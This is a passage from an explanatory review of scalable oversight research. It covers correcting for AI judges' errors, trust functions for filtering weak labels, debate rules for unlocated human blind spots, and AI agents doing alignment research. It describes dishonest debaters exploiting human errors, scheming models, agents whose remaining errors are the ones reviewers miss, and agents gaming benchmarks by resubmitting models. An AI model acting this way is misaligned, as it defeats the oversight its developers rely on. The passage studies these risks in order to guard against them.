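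Another approach is to estimate the judge's error rates from a small checked sample. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) develops this approach into a statistical test. Suppose a judge accepts 55% of a model's answers, with a false-positive rate of 20% and a false-negative rate of 10%. The share of correct answers is then (0.55 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20 − 0.10), or 50%. The checked sample has to come from the model under test, because the judge's error rates can change as a model learns what the judge accepts.

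*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) finds that, with a panel of AI judges, it is usually better to use gold labels to adjust the whole panel's combined probabilities than to find and remove the least accurate judges.

### Deciding when to trust a weak supervisor

Developers can also discard the labels that are most likely to be wrong. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, do this for weak-to-strong training. Their trust function is a small neural network that estimates whether a weak model's label is correct. It uses the weak model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally while producing an answer. The procedure has four steps:

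1. Have the weak model answer questions with known answers, and mark each answer right or wrong.
2. Train the trust function to predict those marks from the activations at the end of each answer.
3. Have the weak model label new questions, and use the trust function to score each label.
4. Keep the labels with the highest scores and train the student on them.

The tests covered multiple-choice questions, mathematics and chess puzzles. The table shows accuracy in percent for five pairs of models. Within each row, the students trained on the same number of examples.

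| Test | Weak model | Student before training | Unfiltered labels | Trusted labels | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Competition mathematics, Qwen | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Mathematics, Gemma and Llama | 43.5 | 45.8 | 43.0 | 51.1 | 51.7 |
| Chess, Qwen | 6.9 | 0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| Chess, OLMo | 28.5 | 0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

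Uzunoğlu and colleagues compare the improvement from training on trusted labels with the improvement from training on correct answers. In the Llama test, the scores to two decimal places give a ratio of (51.08 − 45.76) / (51.72 − 45.76), or about 89%, slightly less than the 92% the paper reports. That test is the best evidence for the method, because unfiltered labels made the student worse. In the Qwen mathematics test, unfiltered labels already provided most of the gain, and Qwen models have improved on mathematics even with random rewards.

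On chess, the Qwen student did better with trusted labels than with correct answers, mainly because of which puzzles the trust function selected. When the researchers kept those puzzles but replaced the weak model's moves with the official ones, the student still scored 43.6%. The selected puzzles were easier than average, but randomly chosen puzzles of the same difficulty, with the weak model's labels, gave only 35.9%. Repeating the procedure, with each student as the next weak model, raised the final score to 48.2%. The OLMo student, however, stayed 13 points below the result with correct answers.

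The method needs many gold labels from a similar task. The trust function's AUC, the chance that it scores a right label above a wrong one, was 0.76 with 100 labeled chess puzzles, 0.84 with 1,000, and 0.96 with 50,000. A trust function trained on one set of multiple-choice questions had an average AUC of 0.92 on other sets, but one trained on chess had an AUC of only 0.56 on multiple-choice questions, little better than guessing. When the researchers trained a trust function on ordinary mathematics problems and used it on harder ones, about 31% of the labels it kept were wrong.

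The developer also has to decide how many labels to keep. Uzunoğlu and colleagues suggest using a small set of gold labels from the new task to choose a cutoff score. If *n* of those items score above the cutoff and a fraction *r* of their labels are wrong, the true error rate is at most

*r* + √(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Even if none of the labels above the cutoff is wrong, showing with 95% confidence that at most 10% are wrong takes 150 gold labels above it. The formula also assumes that the developer chose the cutoff beforehand. In one demonstration, keeping the error rate below 10% meant discarding about 84% of the weak labels.

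A trust function can catch consistent errors because a model's activations may contain signs of a mistake even when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. But the function learns those signs from gold labels, so it may miss kinds of errors that those labels don't cover. It also needs the labeler's activations, so developers can't apply it directly to people. Uzunoğlu and colleagues leave noisy human labels to future work.

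### Blind spots that nobody has located

Debate is meant to let people supervise arguments that are too long to check in full. Suppose an AI model called Alice claims that a proof with 1,000 steps is correct, and another called Bob disagrees. Bob picks the step he thinks is wrong, Alice breaks it into smaller steps, and Bob picks again. They repeat this until the disputed step is small enough for a person to judge.

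Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, treats debate as a way to skip most of a calculation that would be safe but take too much work to carry out in full. In the proof example, the full calculation would require people to answer every small question. Irving points out elsewhere that systematic human bias can make even the full calculation unsafe. Asking several people can deal with random errors, but if they all get the same questions wrong, a dishonest debater can steer the dispute toward one of those questions.

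Irving proposes a change to the rules for blind spots that nobody has located:

1. Assume that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, such as 1%, without knowing which ones.
2. Have Alice defend a claim and Bob try to refute it.
3. Let Bob choose a rule that marks up to a fraction ε of all possible questions.
4. If the debate reaches a marked question, let Bob replace the human answer with any answer he likes.
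5. Accept the claim only if Alice wins anyway.

Suppose Alice's claim is false and looks true only because people are wrong about certain questions. Bob can mark those questions and give the right answers, so Alice loses. The people running the debate don't need to know where the errors are, as long as Bob does.

Some true claims also lose. If Alice's argument depends on a single question, Bob can mark it and give a false answer. Alice therefore needs several lines of argument that don't depend on the same questions. Suppose she has three, each relying on a separate 0.5% of all questions. With ε at 1%, Bob can overrule any two but not all three. Irving says that if both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when some argument for her claim survives errors on any fraction ε of questions.

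The result depends on which questions count toward the 1%. If they are the questions people normally receive, people could satisfy the assumption and still be wrong about every strange question, as long as strange questions make up less than 1% of the normal ones. Trained debaters might ask those strange questions. Bob could also mark them all, leaving Alice unable to prove anything that depends on them.

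The other option is to count the questions that come up in debates between trained models. Developers can observe those questions directly but have less reason to assume that people answer 99% of them correctly. The questions also change as the debaters learn, much as a judge's error rate can change during reinforcement learning.

Another problem is practical, since Bob's rule has to cover more questions than he could list. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate and asking Cliff whether to overrule each question. The developers can test Cliff on a random sample of questions to make sure he doesn't overrule too many. But Cliff would have to work out much of his strategy in advance, and Irving isn't sure how to avoid that.

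In a comment on the proposal, Wei Dai asks how experiments could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answers to check people's answers against. Irving replies that larger teams with more time and expertise can give better answers to some questions. If such a team found no errors in people's answers to 300 randomly chosen questions, the 95% upper limit on the error rate would be about 1%. But this requires knowing which questions to sample from, which Irving admits is hard, and the team might share the blind spot of the people it is checking.

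Irving's other suggestion, which he concedes "isn't amazing", is to raise ε until debate stops making progress on useful tasks, then lower it slightly. This finds the largest error rate the method can tolerate while remaining useful, but it doesn't show how often people are wrong. If debate stops being useful when ε is above 2% and people are wrong on 5% of questions, the tuned method would still be unsafe.

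Dai also worries that the questions relevant to one claim may be a tiny fraction of all questions, so Bob could overrule them all. Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, argues that a single error rate is too simple, because tiredness produces mostly random errors while manipulation can produce predictable ones in a chosen direction. The proposal allows for errors in any direction, but only if their total stays below ε, and a persuasive debater might increase that total.

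### When AI does the safety research

Blind spots that nobody has located would be especially dangerous if developers used AI to do the research meant to make later AI systems safe. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues consider a plan in which AI agents help estimate the chance that the next model is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. They argue that the estimate could be badly wrong even if the agents themselves are not scheming.

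The argument concerns tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding what an honesty test implies about a model's behavior in real use. Training agents to win human approval teaches them to avoid the errors that reviewers notice, so the errors that remain are mostly the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

Suppose a body of research contains 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. They find 74 errors and miss 26. If training removes nine tenths of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones, reviewers find only about 9 errors and miss about 19. The research has improved, but less than it seems to have, because reviewers find about an eighth as many errors as before but miss only about a quarter fewer. If training also made errors more convincing, the number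 they miss could rise.

Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons why errors may be harder to find in research done by AI agents than in research done by people. Agents may make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested for scheming. They may also produce too much work for people to review carefully, or rely on arguments that people can't follow.

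Even research without errors can lead to a wrong conclusion if people treat related findings as independent. Suppose ten papers support a model's safety, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the papers are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million. But if they all rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and all are misleading if it is, the chance is at least 10%. Bowkis and colleagues say that debate and similar methods don't yet have a good way to combine uncertain, related findings. In most sciences later results expose such mistakes, but here people might discover them only after developers have deployed a dangerous model.

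Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) give evidence for a more optimistic view in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten known problems in small open models, including deception and agreeing with users' false beliefs. Three to five benchmarks measured each problem, so the agents didn't need to persuade a human reviewer that a method worked.

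For all ten problems, the agents' top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to larger models, and mostly to conversations in which another AI system probed for bad behavior. This is evidence that the agents had not learned only to satisfy particular tests. However, optimizing for a single benchmark did not produce improvements that carried over.

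The agents also outperformed 28 experienced researchers on all seven problems for which the researchers submitted ideas. But the comparison was uneven, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and most of it was crude. In 26 of the 39, the agent resubmitted the same model in case random variation gave it a higher score. Scoring each model several times would make this less effective. The researchers acknowledge, though, that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

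These results don't contradict Bowkis and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues say their results may not apply to research that is hard to supervise. The disagreement is over how much safety research can be turned into measurable problems. In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?*, Carlsmith (2025) is fairly optimistic about experimental work, which resembles ordinary science that people have a good record of evaluating. But someone still has to decide what to measure, and an agent can't improve its score on a failure nobody has built a test for.

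For research without such measures, Bowkis and colleagues propose practicing on problems where the answer is known but the reviewers can't easily see it. Non-experts could review work that experts can judge, or agents could reproduce finished research that is too recent to be in their training data. In another proposed test, one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team tries to find them with AI help. The missed errors would show where reviewers need better methods, but the test can include only the kinds of error the first team thinks to hide.
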